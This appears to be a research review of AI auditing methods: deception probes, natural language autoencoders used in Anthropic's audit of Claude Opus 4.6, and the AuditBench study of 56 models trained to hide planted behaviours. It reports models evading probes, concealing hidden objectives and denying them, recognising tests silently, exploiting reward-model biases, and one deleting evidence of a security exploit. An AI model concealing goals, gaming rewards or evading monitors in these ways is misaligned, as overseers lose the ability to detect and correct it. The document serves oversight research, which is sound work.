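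The case for probes rests more on what future models may be able to do. EleutherAI points out that a judge could check many of the contest's lies from general knowledge, and that this will stop working once the suspect model knows more than the judge. This is already a problem in the Liars' Bench dataset in which models deny knowledge they have. The benchmark's text-reading judge, its strongest detector overall, could not detect those lies because nothing in the transcript shows what the model knows. FAR.AI's team built a model that follows a hidden rule and convincingly denies it under questioning, and another that judges the safety of transcripts accurately, except that it always passes its own dangerous ones. A linear probe cannot collude in this way because it has no goals.

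A model could still come to evade a probe, with or without intending to. Kumar cites Bailey and colleagues (2025), who found strings of text that cut a probe's catch rate to near zero when added to a prompt, and Gupta and Jenner (2025), who trained models to go on deceiving while the probe's score fell to chance. Both studies set out to defeat the probe. FAR.AI's team expects less evasion from ordinary training, reasoning that a model needs its internal representations to do its work, and reports surprisingly little evasion in its own experiments. This is still a claim by researchers who favour the method, and even if they are right, probes would have to recognise kinds of lie that nobody had thought to train them on. EleutherAI adds that in long tasks an agent may mislead by omission, which current benchmarks have no good way to label.

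## Turning activations into sentences: the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Auditors cannot train a probe for a problem they have not yet identified. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a tool for that situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how to train language models to write a short English description of any activation, without human labels or a specific question to answer. Anthropic had already used the tool while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions suggested that Opus sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

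### Earlier ways of putting activations into words

Barez and colleagues describe several older methods. The logit lens, from 2020, applies the model's last step, which normally produces next-token probabilities, to the activation at a middle layer. This gives a list of the words the model would rank as most probable if it stopped at that layer. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, first multiplies the activation by a matrix that estimates how changes at that layer affect later output on average, so it can pick up words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce several steps later. Patchscopes, the method used in the earlier experiment with "Diana, Princess of Wales", has the model itself describe the inserted activations. LatentQA fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations.

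The two lenses return single tokens, so a concept such as photoperiodism may show up only as "photo". Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that hasn't been trained to interpret it. LatentQA does train the model for this, but only on examples where researchers already know the answer, usually because they determined it themselves, for instance by instructing the model to sound triumphant. Anthropic's method needs no known answers, because its output is checked against the activation itself.

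### A round trip through English

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

The researchers run ordinary text through the model under study, which stays unchanged, and record its activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The software replaces that token's usual input vector with the recorded activation. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off after the layer being studied. It reads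 only the description, and a final linear step converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Training tries to make the average squared distance between the two activations as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is an original activation, rescaled to length 1, $z$ is a description of it by the verbaliser $V$, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $h$. The two $\mathbb{E}$s are averages over many activations and over the descriptions the verbaliser might write for each. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller error.

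The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error with that of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always returns the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers instead of thousands, and there are four of them.

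| Original activation | Rebuilt from its description | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 |
| (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.4) | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 |
| (0, −1) | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 |

The average error is 0.30. The four originals average to (0, 0), and guessing (0, 0) would give an error of 1 for each. The fraction of variance explained is therefore 1 − 0.30/1 = 0.7. The three Claude models in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8, with Opus 4.6 below the two smaller models throughout training.

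This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore begin with what they call a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text (about 500,000, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum) and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. The verbaliser first learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This alone gives a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's choice of words close to what it learned here. So the descriptions sound like accounts of thinking partly because another Claude model wrote the examples that way, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown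 biases.

### What the descriptions turned up

Two of the cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report come from the pre-release audit. In one, early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The researchers examined five such transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. In the Russian transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". These early and persistent references made the researchers suspect training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. They searched the training data and found such examples.

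The other case began when ordinary behavioural tests found that Opus sometimes ignored what a tool returned. The researchers asked it to solve a sum with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. To check, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. In the graph, the early answer outweighed the tool's result. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer, and the researchers concluded that the model was registering a mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't settle whether the model meant to mislead.

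The paper adds two experiments that test whether the model uses what the descriptions mention. In one, Opus completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before Opus had written the second line, the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in a description to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Opus's activation at that token. Opus then tended to rhyme on "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, a more precise intervention, did not change the rhyme.

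In the other experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user then asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference vector, odd answers became more common than they did with a random direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions capture a belief the model holds before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, in which the difference vector carries the content of the edit and the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state influences the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions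 or a tendency towards certain outputs. The effect is also fragile, since the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public API.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Developers test models in simulated emergencies, and the results mean less if the model behaves well only because it recognises the simulation. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In the transcript the paper discusses, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test. But the description of one of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

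To measure how often this happens, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each. They flagged the transcript if a language model judged that any of the descriptions showed awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. A separate grader checked whether the model had expressed any suspicion in its own text.

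The paper reports the rate for Anthropic's internal coding sessions. The other three rates below come from *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement Anthropic published with the paper.

| Setting | Signs of awareness in the descriptions |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark | 26% of problems |
| Test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
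| Anthropic staff's own sessions with its coding tool | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Conversations of claude.ai users who had agreed to share data | under 1% |

In the destructive-actions test, Opus never voiced a suspicion. Across seven alignment tests and nine ability tests, the rate was above 5% in ten of the 16. In seven of those ten, the model's own text never expressed awareness.

Because the rule flags a transcript for any one of 50 descriptions, small errors add up. If the verbaliser and the grader together made an error on 1 description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts with no awareness in them. Both of the flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method can pick up the topic of a conversation as well as the model's view of its situation. The researchers treat 4% as an approximate noise floor, and warn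 that a rate of 20% does not mean the model is 20% confident that it is being tested.

The grader also accepted different kinds of evidence. For the science benchmark GPQA, it counted a description that mentioned a "GPQA-style question", and for SWE-bench Verified, one that noted the task's format. A model that has read a lot about public benchmarks may well recognise the format without drawing any conclusion about who is watching. That seems different from suspecting a trap in the blackmail scenario, and such recognition probably accounts for a good deal of the 26% for SWE-bench.

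The researchers could not check the measure against the model's actual belief, so they changed conditions that ought to affect that belief. They steered Opus towards awareness of testing in six evaluations, and the measured rate rose in all of them. Steering the other way lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a formal multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a casual message from someone asking which compound they had just made in a lab. The rewritten prompts gave equal or lower rates, although several of the differences were within the noise.

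Together with the gap between evaluations and ordinary use, these results make it unlikely that the measure is just random invention by the verbaliser. They are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested, because, as Šekrst and Geld note, a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same manipulations in the same way. The rewritten chemistry question, for example, removes both the exam format and any reason to suspect an exam.

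The blackmail test also shows that a low rate of awareness in the descriptions is weak evidence that a model has noticed nothing. It was the only one of the 16 evaluations in which Opus expressed suspicion in its own text more than 5% of the time, yet the descriptions showed awareness less often than the text did. The researchers attribute this partly to sampling, because 50 tokens from a reply of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not show awareness.

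Auditors could also show Opus the transcript and ask whether it came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, as might a probe. They prefer descriptions of activations because a model that rereads the whole transcript may connect clues that it had not connected at the time, and because a deceptive model might lie. They speculate that the verbaliser has less opportunity to add its own inferences because it receives only one activation at a time.

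Anthropic still uses the tool in its audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers training Claude Opus 4.8 used it to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a security weakness and then deleted the evidence, the tool described the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection.

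### Searching for a planted motivation

Nobody knows everything an auditor ought to find in a model like Opus 4.6, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. In ordinary training, a separate reward model scores a language model's answers. The earlier researchers had fed Haiku invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor must discover the common cause of these habits, which is that the model has learned that they exploit documented flaws in reward models, and not just notice a single habit such as adding chocolate to recipes.

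The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model, and in different versions of the test it could also search the training data, read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, or use a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of directions from a learned dictionary, and someone then has to label those directions. The researchers trained both autoencoders on general text that did not include the Oxford documents.

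Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data found the motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts when they could read descriptions, and in less than 3% when they could not, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the descriptions across the reply. Some of these descriptions linked the habit to known reward-model biases.

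Descriptions also helped agents that could search all of the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the pretraining text, because those agents soon searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents. Agents that could search more data did worse than this group, apparently because they assumed the fault came from later stages of training and searched mainly there. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents listed, and the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any version of the test.

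A success rate of 12 to 15% is a clear improvement on 3%, but most audits still failed. At 13% per attempt, ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time. An auditor would still have to work out, without a rubric, which of the ten reports was right.

Some features of the test also favoured the tool. The researchers read activations just before the model's midpoint because earlier work on the same model had located the relevant information there. When they trained autoencoders on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth they used for Opus, the explanations mentioned specific biases but never the reward model. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, because they found that the older rules undervalued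 it.

The verbaliser began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained information from the Oxford documents. When it names the study, the name may come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to know what a model has learned, but it matters a great deal to a claim about what the model was representing while it wrote the recipe.

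Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), a group outside Anthropic, had some success with simpler secrets in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used open models trained to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version, and had the verbaliser describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of the models. The next section covers a broader comparison of audit tools on 56 models with planted behaviours.

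### How a false description can score well

The reconstructor needs a description that tells one activation apart from others, which Šekrst and Geld argue is a much weaker requirement than truth. They imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim already gives the reconstructor the activation's rough location. An auditor cares about the second claim, but if it adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it would leave the score unchanged, and so might replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

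Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, which is encouraging. But removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated false claims, so the reconstructor also gets some information from false statements that are close to the truth. Both tendencies were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor a weak check on individual claims. The share of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training, although one might expect it to fall if false claims reduced the reward much.

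*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the objection more directly on one of the autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The reconstructor served as judge, comparing descriptions with the true activation. When the rival descriptions came from other conversations, it chose the right one in all 320 comparisons. When Denamganaï wrote rivals that differed from the original description in a single false claim, it chose the original 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That result may be no better than guessing, since the sample was small (n = 35) and the standard error of 6.7 points puts it only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. A human reader has less information than this judge, because the reader never sees the true activation.

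A description might also pass information to the reconstructor in a form that a reader would overlook. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages of a description, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the drop in quality didn't grow with training. Denamganaï likewise found that having an uninvolved model rewrite the description did little harm to reconstruction. These checks make a private code in the wording or the order of the passages unlikely.

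These tests would not detect a code that lies in which details a description includes. In the rabbit couplet, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt. A reader would discard it as an error, but it may have helped the reconstructor as a sign of light, amateurish verse, and a French translation would keep the detail about the jacket. Consistent with this, reconstruction became substantially worse when the researchers had a model rewrite descriptions to remove contradictory claims. They reply, fairly, that any rewriting that removes material should have this effect, but the result still means that some of what a careful reader would discard was helping the reconstructor.

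Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and look for independent confirmation. They base the first two practices on tests of claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the transcript, and do not extend those results to claims about the model's reasoning or intentions. Šekrst and Geld object that independent confirmation is easiest to get for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden aims, which are the main reason for having such a tool. The Russian replies show, however, that this approach can work for a surprising behaviour whose cause was unknown, because the hypothesis pointed to something the researchers could look for.

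### Do descriptions add anything to the transcript?

Even an accurate description of a model's activations may add nothing to what an auditor can learn from the transcript. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a model given only the input text matched or beat earlier verbalisers on several standard tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model with the full text would probably also score high on the tests they used to track training.

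Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model holds but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of an old book and the native language of an essay's author. Under almost all of 32 phrasings, it judged better from a few descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, so the descriptions did bring out extra information. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better from the text alone. An auditor with a model that strong would have gained little from the descriptions in these cases, and it is unclear how often a frontier model holds information that an equally capable reader of its transcript would miss.

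The results are worse when the question is why a model did something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours from real conversations and found their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". A separate AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Agents that could also read descriptions of the model's activations predicted no better than agents that saw only the transcript. Neither did agents given sparse autoencoders or a question-answering tool similar to LatentQA. The result held with predictors from three companies.

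The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had descriptions that included an explicit statement that one caused the other. This fits the verbaliser's training, which teaches it to describe the state at one token and doesn't reward it for explaining what the model will do with that state.

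Longer training is unlikely to fix this by itself. All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved early in training, but some then declined while the reconstruction kept improving. One that declined was how often the descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had solved without writing out any steps. They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones, with another language model as judge. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout made the descriptions vague. The judge could compare claims only with the text, so the improvement may not carry over to claims about what the model intends.

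The computation required also limits the method. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An auditor of a long transcript therefore has to choose which tokens to examine, and the blackmail test showed how much a sample can miss.

### The developer as its own auditor

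Anthropic trained Opus 4.6, built the tool, chose the cases and published the findings. Claude models also did much of the work, including writing the warm-start summaries, searching for the planted motivation, making the test prompts more realistic and grading the audit reports. This does not make the results wrong, and Anthropic's access to its own training data let it confirm the cause of the Russian replies, which an outside auditor with the same descriptions could only have guessed.

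Anthropic researchers also co-wrote some of the least favourable studies, including the one that found no benefit in predicting the effect of prompt edits and the one that found harm from longer training. Anthropic has released its training code and several trained autoencoders for open models, and Denamganaï's test used one of these. But outsiders have neither Opus 4.6's weights nor its verbaliser, so they cannot repeat the measurements of how often the model recognised a test.

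## Testing audit tools on 56 models with planted behaviours

Researchers can score an audit only if they already know what is wrong with the model. So they train a behaviour into the model, keep it secret from the auditor, and count how often the auditor finds it. They often call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the animals that biologists study in place of people.

### Four teams and one model

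In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had human auditors investigate the model with the chocolate recipes, which exploits supposed flaws in reward models and conceals that it does. Four teams worked without knowing anything about its training, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

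Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in that exercise. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, describe the teams as identifying the objective by inspecting which of the autoencoder's features were active. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions $d_i$ by rewriting each activation $h$ as a sum of a few of them. In its basic form, training minimises

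$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0$$

where $b$ is a constant and $f_i$ measures how strongly direction $i$ is present. The penalty $\lambda$ discourages the network from using many directions at once, so most of the $f_i$ are zero for any one token. Another language model then usually reads passages in which a direction is strongly active and writes a label for it. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of work on sparse coding, and date its use on models with billions of weights to about mid-2024.

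In an invented example, a model is writing a cake recipe and the active directions are labelled "baking", "measurements" and "errors in automated grading". An auditor would investigate the grading label, because nothing in the recipe explains it. The labels can be wrong, though, and they don't show how the topics relate.

One exercise with four teams cannot separate a tool's value from its users' skill, and the same people cannot audit a model again once they know the answer. Anthropic researchers therefore replaced the people with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one agent uncovered a model's hidden goal and that another, which held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. These tests still covered only a handful of models.

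### Building the 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set. They started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model used in much of the work on deception probes, and trained versions of it to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours appear in many replies, such as flattering the user or becoming steadily more peppy as a conversation goes on. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

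Each behaviour was planted in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary chat. In synthetic document training, it trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. The documents don't show the model itself acting this way, but it does so afterwards when a system prompt says it is PRISM-4.

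After this training, many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would make the audit trivial and poorly imitate a model that hides something competently. The researchers therefore had an automated attacker try to extract confessions from a model playing PRISM-4, and had another model rewrite the confessions so that they gave nothing away. They then trained the models in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the rewritten replies, while Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Both methods reduced confession rates, KTO more than SFT. Models trained on documents still confessed more readily than models trained on transcripts.

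The 56 models combine 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the models not to confess to them. The researchers tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and all 56 showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did.

### The investigator and its tools

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and set system prompts. Once it had written 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if a language model judged any of them correct. The auditor did 16 runs on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, so every overall rate below comes from 896 runs.

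Three of the added tools change how the target receives text. Prefilling forces a reply to begin with words the agent chooses. In user-turn sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In raw-text completion, it continues text outside any conversation. Marks and colleagues had used the last two before. In batch versions of all three, a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, optionally following a hint from the agent, and returned all the target's replies. Another tool gave the agent summaries of 50 selected conversations between the target and Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing program.

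Five white-box tools worked on activations. Two steered the target, one with an honesty direction and the other with a direction computed from prefills that tend to draw out confessions. The remaining three were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

### What the agent found

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
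|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or raw-text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| User-turn sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Raw-text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

No white-box tool performed nearly as well as the batch tools. Whether the white-box tools helped at all depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

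| Behaviour planted by | Trained against confession by | Average effect of the five white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points better |
| Transcripts | SFT | Roughly none |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

The two negative results are weaker than they look, because each rate for chat alone in this table comes from 224 runs and has a sampling error of up to about 3 points. The safer conclusion is that the white-box tools did not help on the KTO models. The training method mattered more than most of the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then with SFT, and in 22.2% on models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points on the latter group, which was the hardest.

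The best tool, batch text completion, also owes much of its lead to one method of planting behaviours. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. These models had learned their behaviour from raw documents, so prompting them to continue raw text is close to prompting them to reproduce their training data. The training data would rarely include 40,000 documents describing a flaw that arose by accident.

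The winning tools don't read activations, but they need control over the exact text the target receives, so they aren't black-box in the everyday sense. Sheshadri and colleagues describe plain chat with a system prompt as similar to what most commercial interfaces offer. An outside auditor limited to such an interface would have the same access as the agent that succeeded 35.5% of the time.

### Why did the black-box tools do better?

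The white-box tools may have been weak. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of target, and steering towards honesty made results worse, because steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained in and the agent chased these false leads. The set-up also put some of the white-box tools at a disadvantage. The autoencoder, logit-lens and oracle tools took no instructions and returned readings from 50 fixed prompts, such as a question about what the model would reveal in debug mode. The agent could not ask for activations from a conversation it had found suspicious. The batch tools accepted hints and produced fresh evidence each time, so the benchmark partly compares fixed reports with tools that can follow a lead.

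The researchers had chosen the white-box tools' settings using 12 of the models, all trained with SFT not to confess. This may be one reason why the tools did better on SFT models. The paper's best example of an autoencoder at work also comes from one of the 12, a document-trained model with a bias against AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, it found the bias in 8 of 16. Although the settings were chosen partly on this model, the result is still evidence that a white-box tool can point an investigation in the right direction. Activation oracles did better on the same model (14 of 16), as did batch prefilling and batch text completion (15 of 16 each).

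There is also good evidence that the agent used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered single-prompt text completion, the agent never called it. When it could prefill the target's responses, it often made the target begin with words the target would probably have chosen anyway. With a model that writes code to pass specific tests without solving the problem, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it the "tool-to-agent gap".

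The same problem affected black-box evidence. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy model described its rising enthusiasm, but the agent misread this as sycophancy. Agents that read the summaries also questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. As a result, they found excessive deference to users more often (41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone) and concern for animals less often (37 against 60). The gap therefore can't by itself explain why white-box tools did worse than black-box ones, although the batch tools had the advantage of running experiments for the agent.

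A more capable agent might use the tools more skilfully and close some of the gap, but Karvonen and colleagues give reasons for doubt. In their test, an agent had to predict the effect of editing a prompt. The white-box tools gave no benefit, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each one. The researchers also examined four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the Russian replies. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, so more capable agents may also need these tools less.

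The remaining explanation is that many planted behaviours are visible in the target's replies. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond appear in ordinary conversation, and the agent reliably identified them with chat alone, so white-box tools have little to add. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran a clearer test in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They planted three biases in a smaller Llama model that answers medical questions, such as choosing a low dose when the patient is Asian, and had an agent audit 163 versions. Agents without white-box tools scored higher on versions whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). White-box tools raised scores on the racial bias, while steering towards honesty lowered scores on a bias about patients' age.

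This explanation doesn't cover everything in AuditBench. The model that favours Anthropic researchers gives no sign of it in a conversation with anyone else, and none of the white-box tools helped. Batch user-turn sampling, which makes the target write the user's side of a conversation, found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both trained against confession with SFT. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies. The behaviour was hidden from ordinary questioning but easy to find with an unusual prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another exercise, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The ranking of tools therefore probably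 depends on which behaviour is hidden.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy for white-box tools to find. Training on a narrow set of examples leaves traces in activations even on unrelated prompts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor can often succeed by looking for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, such as a secret word. In the natural behaviours they studied, the cause was a feature of the prompt, like the parameter names "max" and "min" in the earlier coding example. An auditor who gets those names from a tool learns nothing that isn't already in the transcript. This could explain why they found no benefit from the kinds of tools that had helped in auditing games.

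Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They trained two models of about a billion weights each to hold false beliefs about baking cakes, to favour Italian food, or to bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the behaviour appeared about equally often. One method mixed the behaviour into the preference data that the developers of OLMo, an open model, had used in its original training, which is closer to how a flaw might arise by accident. The model trained this way was usually one of the two hardest in its group to read with activation oracles or steering.

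Training a fresh model on the replies of one that already had the behaviour had a larger effect. An investigator with activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in these second-hand models and 41.1% of the time in comparable first-hand ones. The ranking of the other methods changed from one behaviour to another, and sometimes from one base model to the other. Sparse autoencoders gave too little signal for the researchers to include them in the main results. These were tiny models with harmless quirks, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a 70-billion-weight model, but the results show that a tool's score can depend heavily on a choice unrelated to the flaw.

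Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Wang and colleagues compared two small models with false beliefs about cakes, both of which showed the behaviour 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other kept repeating itself, and the logit lens produced relevant words more often for the first. Across 19 such models, the lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). On the medical models, the relationship depended on the bias. A related tool, the Jacobian lens, revealed less about gender-biased models with higher chat quality, but more about racially biased models that answered medical questions more accurately. These are correlations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and they do not point to a simple correction for AuditBench's results.

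Some of AuditBench's KTO models continued past the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this defect to the training data, in which an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. They fixed the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments, so the figures here come from the corrected models. Checks on three of the retrained models showed that they kept about 95% of the original model's ability to follow instructions, though they sometimes wandered off topic or made up facts. The researchers found the defect only because they searched 11,060 transcripts of their own agent's investigations for anything odd.

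### From AI investigators to human auditors

Sheshadri and colleagues did not have people audit the 56 models, so the benchmark cannot show directly whether a tool that helps their agent would help a person. The indirect evidence is mixed. Human teams and AI agents both found the objective of Marks and colleagues' model. User-turn sampling and raw-text completion had been useful in that research, but they did not help Sheshadri and colleagues' agent until the researchers automated the choice of prompts. Raw output from the autoencoders and oracles was also too long and noisy for the agent and needed several rounds of filtering.

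Tools that work for an agent may suit people badly. One batch call can return 100 replies of up to 128 tokens each, or roughly 9,600 words, which would take a person about 40 minutes to read. An agent can read several such batches in one investigation. But a person might do better than Haiku 4.5 with a short list of autoencoder features. Anyone who saw features about competitive programming would probably ask the target to write some code, though nobody tested this.

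The scoring differs from a real audit as well, because AuditBench does not penalise wrong guesses as long as one of the ten is right. It also includes no models without a planted behaviour, so it cannot measure how often the agent would report one that isn't there. This matters most for tools such as honesty steering, which produced false confessions.

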